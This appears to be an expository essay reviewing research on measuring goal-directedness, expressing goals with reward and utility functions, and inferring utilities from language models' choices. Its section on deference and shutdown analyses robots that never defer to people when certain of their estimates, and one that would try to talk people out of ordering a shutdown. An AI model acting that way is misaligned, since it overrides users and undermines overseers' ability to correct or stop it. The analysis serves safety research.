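Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation. A device explanation lists how the system responds to each input. An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system pursues it reasonably well. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

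P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

where each M is the probability that explanations of that kind gave to the observed behaviour, averaged over all the explanations considered.

A falling stone is better described as a device than as an agent, because Newton's laws directly explain why it follows a parabola. If we said that the stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain the parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat if the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is much easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is short and the network's millions of numerical weights look arbitrary.

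Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four balloons. The only goals they considered were reaching each of the balloons. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of each path, so lower numbers mean a better explanation:

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
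| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.5 | 92.1 |

This measure gives odds of about 940 to 1 that the triangle that goes straight to a balloon is an agent. The one that takes nearly twice as many steps as it needs also counts as an agent, because it was unlikely to reach the balloon by accident. The one that changes course looks like a device. But when Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals along the way, its score as an agent improved from 92.1 to 30.3, and it counted as an agent instead.

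Another triangle followed the walls and was classified as a device. The four goals did not include "stay close to a wall", and adding it as a fifth might have changed the result.

The result also depends on which devices are considered. If they include every computer program, any agent can be imitated by a device whose description is only a fixed amount longer, which limits how strong the evidence for an agent can be. Favouring programs that run quickly instead risks making everything look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting the length of each goal's description twice to offset this. The correction may be sensible, but whether a system is classed as an agent then depends partly on how large the correction is.

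### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with some level of competence, than by guessing at random. For a single decision,

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln P(decision, given β and the goal) − ln(1 / number of options)]

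In one example, cheese lies to a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80 percent of the time. If the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, the Boltzmann formula fits best with β = ln 2, which predicts exactly 80 percent. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two options.

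A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because MEG allows β to be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. But neither version distinguishes a mouse that hates cheese from an anti-rational mouse that loves it.

A stone scores 0 for any goal, because nothing it does affects the result. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a stone that craves cheese. It can't move, so its behaviour is already the best it could do. The score of 0 therefore reflects a lack of evidence and doesn't show that the stone has no goal.

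MacDermott and colleagues' formula also applies to thermostats, though they don't discuss them. A thermostat that always turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm scores 0.69 for each decision, like the perfect mouse. These scores add up, so over 200 decisions the thermostat would score about 139. That is slightly more than the score of about 136 for a program that finds the single best of 30 moves 40 times in a row. A high MEG is therefore strong evidence that the goal matters to the behaviour, but a system doesn't have to be sophisticated to have one.

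MacDermott and colleagues also calculated MEG for policies in a small grid where the agent must reach a goal beside a cliff while the wind sometimes blows it off course. When the goal was one square wide, the optimal policy scored 37.8 for the true reward function. When the goal was four squares wide, it scored only 18.9, since a wider goal is easier to reach by luck. A search over other utility functions found one that scored 35.4. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true one. The goal that best predicts an agent's behaviour may therefore not be its real goal, even when the agent performs perfectly.

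MEG also depends on what the candidate utility functions can cover. If they can cover the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, as Shah's construction would suggest. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that there would be little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. But if they leave out what the system cares about, the score may be misleadingly low.

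### Policies that suit many goals

The measure in Xu and Rivera (2024), *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, doesn't look for one goal that fits. It compares two ways of generating a policy at random:

G(policy) = P(policy, if we draw a reward function and take an optimal policy) / P(policy, if we draw a policy directly)

A thermostat that reads "cold" or "warm" and turns the heating on or off has four possible policies, so drawing one directly gives each a probability of 1/4. If rewards depend only on whether the room ends up comfortable, half of all reward functions favour comfort. The usual thermostat policy is optimal for these, so G = (1/2) / (1/4) = 2. Always leaving the heating on is never optimal, so it has G = 0. But if each combination of reading and action has its own random reward, all four policies are equally likely to be optimal, and each has G = 1. A rock has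 only one policy, so it also has G = 1, which is no evidence in either direction.

As a substitute for simplicity, Xu and Rivera prefer reward functions that assign rewards to only a few states or transitions. They can't calculate G in larger environments, so they train a classifier to guess which method produced a policy. In random worlds with ten states, the most useful clue was how often the policy stayed in the same state, and policies that kept moving looked more goal-directed.

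This clue may have misled the classifier in a taxi-driving game. Xu and Rivera altered trained policies so that the taxi moved in about half of the states where it had stayed put. To their surprise, the classifier rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals, probably because it had learned to detect movement.

The researchers also fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Some copies got feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), and others on only one or ten tokens. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity could distinguish these groups, even on a different set of problems. This is evidence that the kind of feedback has a detectable effect on a model's internal activity, but detecting that a model got sparse feedback is far from showing that it has a goal.

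### Language models that have a stated goal

Evaluators can avoid the search for a utility function by giving the model a goal and measuring how hard it tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from ability with the ratio

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

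In one task, a model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure them any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 percent. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and they would have averaged 17 cm if the model had measured as carefully as it does when measuring is its only task. Its goal-directedness (GD) is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

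Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, with three to five blocks and 30 runs per setting. Most were not fully goal-directed. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the ratio reflects something stable about them. These models are now far behind the best, so the method will stay relevant longer than the scores.

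A low score here is informative because the prompt sets the goal before anyone looks at the behaviour. But the model may be pursuing the goal of a tall tower only weakly, or it may be successfully pursuing a second goal, such as finishing quickly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt and that training may have given the models other goals.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with an analysis of a model's internal representations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate 300 grids ten times each. The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference.

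When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67.3 percent of the time.

This behaviour would fit a utility function with a small bonus for keys, a mistaken belief that the key might be needed, or a habit learned from text about games. To get evidence beyond behaviour, Arghal and colleagues trained classifiers to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The classifiers recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with this map. A move that is wrong on the real grid but right on the model's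 own map suggests a false belief rather than a different goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system can settle such questions, because different internal arrangements can produce the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given only the networks' weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. Goals are hard to identify from weights, however, and Arghal and colleagues had more success using internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard's broader objection, which is harder to answer, is that a measure can only compare goals that somebody has written down. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese, for example, may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

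### What a good fit supports

Suppose a utility function based only on price predicts 95 of the booking assistant's last 100 bookings. An evaluator can reasonably expect it to predict most of the next 100, if the requests and the website stay the same.

Before concluding that the assistant is aiming at low prices, the evaluator needs to rule out simpler explanations. If the website lists the cheapest flight first, the rule "book the first flight" may predict the same 95 bookings. The evaluator can test which explanation is right by shuffling the list. If the assistant still books the cheapest flight 93 times out of 100, the result supports the price explanation, which the test could have contradicted.

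The assistant might still want low prices only because they please the user. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the bookings affect the user's approval only through the price, the assistant will look at least as goal-directed towards the price as towards approval. The evaluator would have to find a case where a low price and the user's approval conflict, such as a cheap flight at four in the morning that the user would hate.

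No set of bookings can rule out that the assistant prefers high prices and always picks the option it ranks lowest. The evaluator has good reason to dismiss that possibility, because the developers trained the assistant to choose competently, and such training is far more likely to produce competent choices than perfectly backwards ones. But that reason comes from knowing how the developers built the assistant, not from how well a hypothesis about its goals fits the bookings.

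## What follows for specifying an AI system's goals

An engineer who specifies a system's goal has to choose a form for it. Suppose the cleaning robot runs for ten turns, and on each turn it gets one of two battery readings and takes one of two actions. There are 4¹⁰ possible histories, or about a million. A utility function over whole histories can give each one its own number, so it can represent any goal that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A reward function that depends only on the current reading and action has just four numbers, and many goals can't be expressed that way.

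The larger function is much less useful for training. Suppose the engineer uses the whole-history construction, which rewards only runs that follow the intended policy throughout. A robot that starts by acting at random will follow the policy for all ten turns about once in 1,000 runs. It gets 0 in every other run, whether it makes one mistake or nine, so it can learn almost nothing from those runs.

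For a similar reason, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, doubt that it is reasonable to learn from rewards based on whole histories, since the number of histories grows so quickly with their length. They ask instead what a Markov reward can express, which is a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state.

### Keeping to one side

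Abel and colleagues define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories of a fixed length. They prove that each kind includes a task, in some environment, that no Markov reward can express.

An example with two states is enough to show why. Suppose a delivery robot alternates between two corridors and can keep left or right in each. Either side is fine as long as the robot uses the same side in both, so that people know where to walk. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first corridor, L₂ and R₂ the rewards in the second, and γ the discount factor.

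| Policy | Value of one trip through both corridors |
|---|---|
| Always left | L₁ + γL₂ |
| Always right | R₁ + γR₂ |
| Left, then right | L₁ + γR₂ |
| Right, then left | R₁ + γL₂ |

The values of "always left" and "always right" add up to the same total as the values of the two mixed policies. If "always left" and "always right" are both optimal, with value V, then the values of the mixed policies add up to 2V. Neither can have a value above V, so each has a value of exactly V and is also optimal. The designer can't make both consistent policies even slightly better than both mixed ones, because then the totals would differ.

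In Abel and colleagues' version, the agent must take different actions in the two states, which is the same problem with the action labels swapped in one state. Changing the discount factor or how actions lead from state to state doesn't help. On a grid, the instruction "always move in the same direction" fails for the same reason.

One option is to choose the desired behavior and reward only that. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) does this with a version of Shah's construction that gives +1 for each prescribed action and −1 for any other, but the designer must already know the right policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, add that training in complex environments often fails to find the best policy. The reward therefore also has to rank imperfect policies sensibly, and making the right policy optimal doesn't guarantee that.

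Another solution is to give the robot some memory. If the state includes the side the robot used last, a reward of 1 for using that side again expresses the task. But each yes-or-no fact about the past that the state must include can double the number of states, so for a goal that depends on ten separate facts, the designer may need 1,024 copies of every original state.

Designers can at least check whether a Markov reward can express a given task in a given environment. Abel and colleagues give an efficient method that either finds such a reward or establishes that there is none. They applied it to tasks defined as randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some of the tasks were inexpressible, and the share rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also prove that a task can be expressible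 in each of two environments even though no single reward function expresses it in both. Designers may therefore need different reward functions for the same task in different buildings.

### When a reward is enough

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the "reward hypothesis", that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which goals fit this hypothesis. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories. A Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, called temporal γ-indifference. The proof also exists in a computer-checkable form.

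The fifth axiom concerns what happens when we put the same step t in front of two possible futures, A and B. In terms of utilities, it requires that

U(t, then A) − U(t, then B) = γ(t) × [U(A) − U(B)]

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the step. A step can shrink the gap between two futures or remove it, but can't reverse it. The delivery robot needs a reversal: after keeping left, left is better in the next corridor, and after keeping right, right is better. Its goal satisfies the first four axioms, since a utility of 1 for consistent histories and 0 for the others represents it, but it violates the fifth.

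Bowling and colleagues show that rewards can still express a goal that satisfies only the first four axioms, provided that the rewards can depend on the entire history. The reward for a step is the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. Computing this reward may require a complete memory of the past, which the agent and the person training it may both lack.

Some ordinary requirements also violate the earlier axioms. Suppose an autonomous taxi should save as much time as possible while keeping its average risk of an accident at or below 2 percent. Plan A saves 2 minutes with a risk of 1 percent, and plan B saves 10 minutes with a risk of 3 percent. A is better, because B is over the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxi follows its plan or stays parked, which saves no time and carries no risk. Plan A then saves 1 minute on average with a risk of 0.5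 percent, and plan B saves 5 minutes with a risk of 1.5 percent. Both are within the limit, so B is now better. Mixing each plan with the same third option has reversed the preference, which independence forbids. Bowling and colleagues give an example with this structure and another that violates continuity.

Skalse and Abate consider a designer who starts with several reward functions, such as one for speed and one for safety. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the designer's ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out strict priorities among the rewards, limits on individual rewards, and the aim of making the lowest reward as high as possible.

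Instructions about what an agent could have done, such as "you should always be able to return to the start," are hard to express even with utilities over histories. A designer can't tell from a record of the rooms a robot visited whether a door had locked behind it, unless they already know which rooms have no way back.

Later work has mostly looked for richer ways to express goals. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts with preferences over full histories and adds conditions, such as requiring the agent to always agree with its future self. From these it derives a step-by-step form for the utilities and uses that form to replace histories with states. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares eleven ways of writing goals, including temporal logic, which can state requirements about the order of events. Most can express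 more than a Markov reward, though some are harder to compute with.

### Gaps, and whether a machine asks first

A reward function also ranks every option against every other. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object that writing one forces the goal to satisfy all five axioms, even if the goal involves values that people may be unable to compare, such as happiness and justice. Designers could instead allow incomplete preferences, since an agent that remembers what it has turned down can avoid sure losses without ranking every option.

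In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that incomplete preferences also matter for whether a machine defers to people. They build on a game devised by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to a person, who then either allows the plan or switches the robot off. The robot maximises the person's utility but has to learn it from the person's choices.

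Suppose a travel assistant can change a user's booking. It assigns equal probability to the change being worth 4 or −2 to the user, and leaving the booking alone is worth 0. Making the change without asking has an expected value of 1. Asking a user who always answers correctly, and following the answer, has an expected value of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. If the user answers wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 2 − 3e, which is better than acting when e is less than 1/3. But if the assistant assigns probability 1 to the change being worth 4, asking is worth only 4(1 − e), so any chance of error makes asking worse than acting.

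Benavoli and colleagues study a robot that learns from a set of comparisons. They prove that deferring to the person is always optimal if the robot is uncertain and the person never errs, and never optimal if the robot has no uncertainty and the person sometimes errs. In their 1,000 simulations, where the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons, a robot that kept only a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred.

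Forcing people to choose can make them look more error-prone than they are. Suppose one flight saves 3 units of time, another adds 3 units of comfort, and the user has no fixed rate for trading time against comfort. When forced to choose, the user puts a weight on time that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7, and the rest on comfort, and so picks the faster flight two-thirds of the time. An assistant that assumes a single utility function may settle on the average weight of 0.55, which makes the faster flight worth 1.65 and the more comfortable one 1.35. It will then treat a third of the user's choices as mistakes. If it is also certain of its estimate, it will book the faster flight without asking.

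Benavoli and colleagues would let the user answer that the flights are incomparable. They represent such preferences with several utility functions, here one for time and one for comfort. Under one of the two rules they consider, an option beats another only if it does at least as well on every function and better on at least one. They prove that under this rule, no other option beats deferring to a person who makes no errors, even if the robot is certain of every function.

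When neither flight dominates, the robot has no reason not to ask, but it may have no reason to ask either. If the user also makes real mistakes, a robot with no uncertainty still does better by not asking. Allowing gaps removes one bad reason for overruling people, but the robot defers mostly because it is uncertain.

### Layers instead of prices

Another option is to give up continuity, so that one requirement can outrank everything else. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, compare this with limits and penalties. Suppose a robot can take one of three routes:

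| Route | Minutes | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 0.1% |
| C | 5 | 1% |

If the designer adds a penalty of 3 minutes per percentage point of risk, the totals for routes A, B and C are 12, 9.3 and 8 minutes, and the robot takes C. With a penalty of 40 minutes, the totals are 12, 13 and 45, and it takes A. If the designer instead limits risk to 0.5 percent and the robot must pick a single route, the limit rules out C and the robot takes B. If it may randomise, it can take C four times in nine and B otherwise, for an average risk of 0.5 percent and an average time of about 7.2 minutes.

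A lexicographic utility uses each lower layer only to break ties in the layers above it. The pair of numbers for the cleaning robot that put avoiding the hallway first is an example. With risk in the first layer and time in the second, the robot takes route A, and would do so even if A took 12 hours. No finite penalty on risk can guarantee this, because a long enough detour would outweigh it.

Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence have a layered representation of this sort, even if they violate continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues add that two layers are enough if one outcome is so bad that any extra chance of it outweighs all other considerations, and preferences among the remaining outcomes satisfy continuity. They extend the result to decisions over time and prove that, with suitable discounting, some policy that assigns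 one action to each state is optimal from every starting state. Problems with constraints don't always have such a policy.

Strict priority suits only things nobody would trade away, which Shakerinava and colleagues admit may be uncommon. It also works badly when options rarely tie. Benavoli and colleagues describe a robot that puts "do not kill" first and so refuses to drive to get coffee, because any drive carries some chance of a fatal accident. Even a robot that had to drive would accept a day's delay to lower that chance by one in a billion.

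They think an instruction to shut down is a better candidate for the top layer, since it is clear and people can prepare for its effects, for example by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. The robot should never block a shutdown that a person has ordered and never cause one that nobody ordered. Its preferences about its task should also be independent of its preferences about shutdown. This last condition implies that its utility is a sum:

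U = (value of being on or off) + (value of the task)

Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a robot can meet the other two conditions for every task only if the first term depends on what the person has ordered, as a bonus for obeying would. If a task is worth between 0 and 10, a bonus of 11 is enough, because evading the shutdown can gain the robot at most 10. But if evading lets the robot complete three such tasks, it may gain 30, and the bonus is too small. An infinite bonus doesn't help, because every obedient act would then have infinite utility and the robot couldn't compare them. A layered utility solves this by putting 1 for obeying or 0 for disobeying in the first layer and the value of all the tasks in the second.

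The robot may not learn this from examples. If its training data records people's choices but not whether they had ordered a shutdown, the robot will learn to prefer whichever state was more common. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building in the obedience term and having the robot learn only the value of the task.

The proof also assumes that whether the person gives the order is settled before the robot chooses, but a capable system might be able to influence this. If we applied the same utilities to the robot's choice of whether to do so, obeying would score 1 in the first layer with or without an order to shut down, and the second layer would favour whichever case let the robot finish more work. The robot would never disobey an order to shut down, but it would have a reason to talk people out of giving one.

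### Coherence within a task

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building tools whose preferences are coherent only locally. Suppose a booking tool will pay up to £40 to save an hour on a business trip and up to £10 on a holiday. It ranks the flights for each trip consistently, so a user can check whether it chose well. A single utility function can fit both rates only if its outcomes include the type of trip. Even then, the designer hasn't specified whether a better business trip is worth a worse holiday.

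For a tool, this gap is harmless as long as the user decides how much to spend on each trip. It becomes a problem if the user hands over one budget for the whole year, because the tool then has to trade the trips off against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly think that learning a reward function from people is suitable only for narrow tasks where those people are willing to put their values on a common scale.

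### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems with a broader scope should meet norms suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, instead of matching preferences, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those norms. One person's preferences change over time and across contexts, so it is unclear which of them an assistant should match. Adding up many people's preferences also confuses what people think a system may do with how they would like everything to turn out.

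Suppose a user could save £200 by claiming an airline's bereavement fare when nobody has died. An assistant that acts only on the user's preferences will lie if the user cares more about £200 than about honesty. An assistant that follows the norms of its role will refuse, because the airline and its other customers also have a say in what booking assistants may do.

A defender of expected utility theory could reply that such a norm is just a constraint on the utility function. There are several ways to write it:

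- The designer can set a price on lying. With a price of £500 the assistant refuses to lie for £200, but it will lie for £600.
- Honesty can go in a higher layer than money. The assistant then won't lie at any price, but its preferences violate continuity.
- Every history in which the assistant meets all its norms can get a utility of 1, and every other history 0. This satisfies all four axioms, but the assistant no longer cares which honest booking it makes. If the designer adds a small bonus for cheap fares, the assistant will again accept some small risk of lying to get one.

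All three require outcomes that include how the assistant got the fare. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies rewards that depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent produced it. Such a reward can't penalise the lie if the outcome is just a ticket and its price. The paper also assumes that the designer's true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation. A full set of norms for an assistant would probably be at least as hard to write down.

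Other norms are harder to translate. Suppose a refunds assistant may either accept or reject late claims, as long as it treats every customer alike. As in the problem of the two corridors, no Markov reward can express this rule unless the state records how the assistant treated earlier customers. A rule that the taxi's overall risk must stay below 2 percent can't be written as a utility function, even one over whole histories, because the risk isn't a feature of any single history.

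For the norms that can be translated, the reply shows that utility functions are a flexible notation, but not that expected utility theory is the standard. Abel and Ho compare a reward function to a sentence's form, and the ranking of policies it represents to the sentence's meaning. On this view, putting a norm into the utility function restates it in another language. An assistant that lies to the airline does wrong because the norm forbids lying, and that would be true even if nobody had written a utility function. If the negotiators had agreed to allow the lie, a utility function could have represented that norm equally well.

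The theory sets its own standard for choices the norms leave open. If the user has assigned numerical values to the honest bookings, an assistant that picks one with a lower expected value than another has made a mistake, even though it has broken no norm.

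## What experiments on language models show

Designers don't write down a utility function for a general-purpose language model, so researchers have tried to infer one from the model's choices. Their experiments fix a list of outcomes in advance, so a model can fail their tests. But the tests differ in what they require, and only some of the requirements come from the axioms of expected utility theory.

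### Utilities from forced choices

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote roughly 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which one the model would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". Since 500 outcomes form nearly 125,000 pairs, an algorithm selected the most informative ones. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

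They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the formula predicts an even split. If their averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, it predicts that the model will choose the better one about 84 percent of the time. The formula is similar to Boltzmann choice, but with normally distributed noise.

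The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Cycles were also rarer in larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples of outcomes contained a cycle, compared with the 25 percent expected if each choice between two outcomes were made at random. Simple classifiers could also estimate the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models.

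Mazeika and colleagues also treated decisiveness as a sign of completeness, and found that larger models were more decisive. This is a weak test of the axiom, because an agent with a preferential gap, such as the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, could still happen to pick the same option every time.

The experiment with lotteries comes closer to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The researchers fitted a utility to gambles such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared it with the average utility of the prizes, weighted by probability. If receiving nothing has a utility of 0 and receiving $100 has a utility of 2, the gamble should have a utility of 1. The average gap between the two shrank as models became more capable, even when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election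 should be an average over the possible candidates.

This test requires more than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does. The theorem derives the gaps between utilities from choices among lotteries, while the Thurstonian model derives them from how often an agent's choice between the same options changes. An agent could satisfy all four axioms and still fail the test if the two scales differed. Even so, the scales came closer together in more capable models.

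Another trend fits less well with the idea that models become more coherent as they grow. When the researchers offered models $1,000 now or a larger sum after a delay of up to 60 months, larger models' choices increasingly fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Suppose an agent values a reward n months away at 1/(1 + n) of its size. It values $1,500 in 18 months at about $79 and $1,000 in 12 months at about $77, so it plans to wait for the larger sum. A year later, the $1,000 is available immediately. If the agent applies the same curve again, it values the $1,500, now six months away, at only about $214, so it takes the $1,000 instead. None of the four axioms forbids this reversal, because they concern preferences at one time, but it violates the further constraint that preferences should stay consistent over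 time.

Utilities that fit a model's choices well can still be unacceptable. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

### Rankings that exist only on average

Combining answers from both orders of presentation can hide what a model does in each order. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, kept the orders separate. They gave five models pairs of sentences describing moral violations and asked which was worse. Each sentence broke one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. The seven principles form 21 pairs, and each model judged every pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices. The researchers read the choice probabilities directly from the models' scores for "1" and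 "2", so there was no sampling error.

In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles fitted the choices, meaning that the model picked the higher-ranked violation at least half the time in every pair. A model choosing at random would produce a ranking in only about one set in 416, since there are 7! = 5,040 rankings and 2²¹ possible patterns of choice. The models' choices therefore had considerable structure, though the other 24 sets contained cycles. Only eight sets fitted a ranking with at least 90 percent agreement in every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

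Swapping the order of the sentences changed the ranking, or the cycles, in 26 of the 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked harm to people's physical well-being as the worst violation before the swap and second from last after it, and most of the other principles moved in the opposite direction too. The order of the sentences seems to have affected Grok's ranking in that set more than their content did.

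When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, the inconsistency largely disappeared. Four of the five models now had a single ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. An example with three options shows how averaging can create an order:

| Presentation | Chooses A over B | Chooses B over C | Chooses A over C |
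|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Second order | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

When the options are presented in the first order, the model usually picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. In the second order, it usually picks B over A, C over B, and A over C, which is the reverse cycle. Averaging the results across both orders gives a consistent ranking of A above B above C, but the model doesn't show this ranking in either order.

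*Utility Engineering* also found its low rate of cycles in averaged choices, so the rate may overstate how consistent the models are in any one presentation. But averaging may not have created the whole result, because the moral violations within each set were roughly similar in severity, and a small bias can tip a close choice more easily than one between outcomes of very different value.

### More of a good thing

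Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, asked whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new outcomes. They took outcomes from the earlier list and built a seven-step ladder around each, with the original in the middle. Each ladder varied one property, such as the quality of a generator, from poor to excellent. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people revised some of them, and GPT-5.5 checked whether the steps were in the right order. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed the checks.

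Each model then compared every step with each of 30 fixed statements, 10 times in each order. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing the win rates of the seven steps against one statement. A curve passed if the win rate never fell from one step to the next. On average, 59.5 percent of curves passed. The lowest score was 10.1 percent, for a version of GLM-4.5 not yet trained as an assistant, and the highest was 80.1 percent, for Claude Opus 4.6 when it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

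| Model | Curves that pass, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning raised the score in five of these six models. Size predicted scores less reliably. The middle model of the GPT-5.4 family did best, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model without reasoning, scored 60 percent, slightly more than the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. This counts against the claim that coherence grows with scale, but the comparison isn't exact, because *Utility Engineering* plotted most of its trends against scores on a test of knowledge, across many model families. Ajayi and colleagues also point out that companies often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect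 of size.

The models responded to the ladders. The researchers fitted a simple rule to 80 percent of the comparisons and used it to predict the rest. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that the rule gives a higher score to a random trial in which the model chose the ladder statement than to a random trial in which it didn't. The average AUC was 0.918, compared with 0.664 when they shuffled the steps.

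The four axioms do not require an agent to prefer more of a good property to less, so an agent that would rather have a mediocre generator than an excellent one violates none of them. However, when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the higher one 97.3 percent of the time on average. If a model prefers step 5 to step 4, step 4 to a fixed statement, and the statement to step 5, its preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity whether or not we assume that more is better.

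But many of the failed curves needn't contain a cycle. If the win rate drops from 0.95 to 0.90, the curve fails even though the model nearly always prefers both steps to the statement. An agent with incomplete preferences could fail too. If it has no preference between the album and the egg, with or without an extra dollar, it may pick the egg over the album but the album over the egg plus a dollar. These choices look like a reversal, but the agent's strict preferences don't form a cycle.

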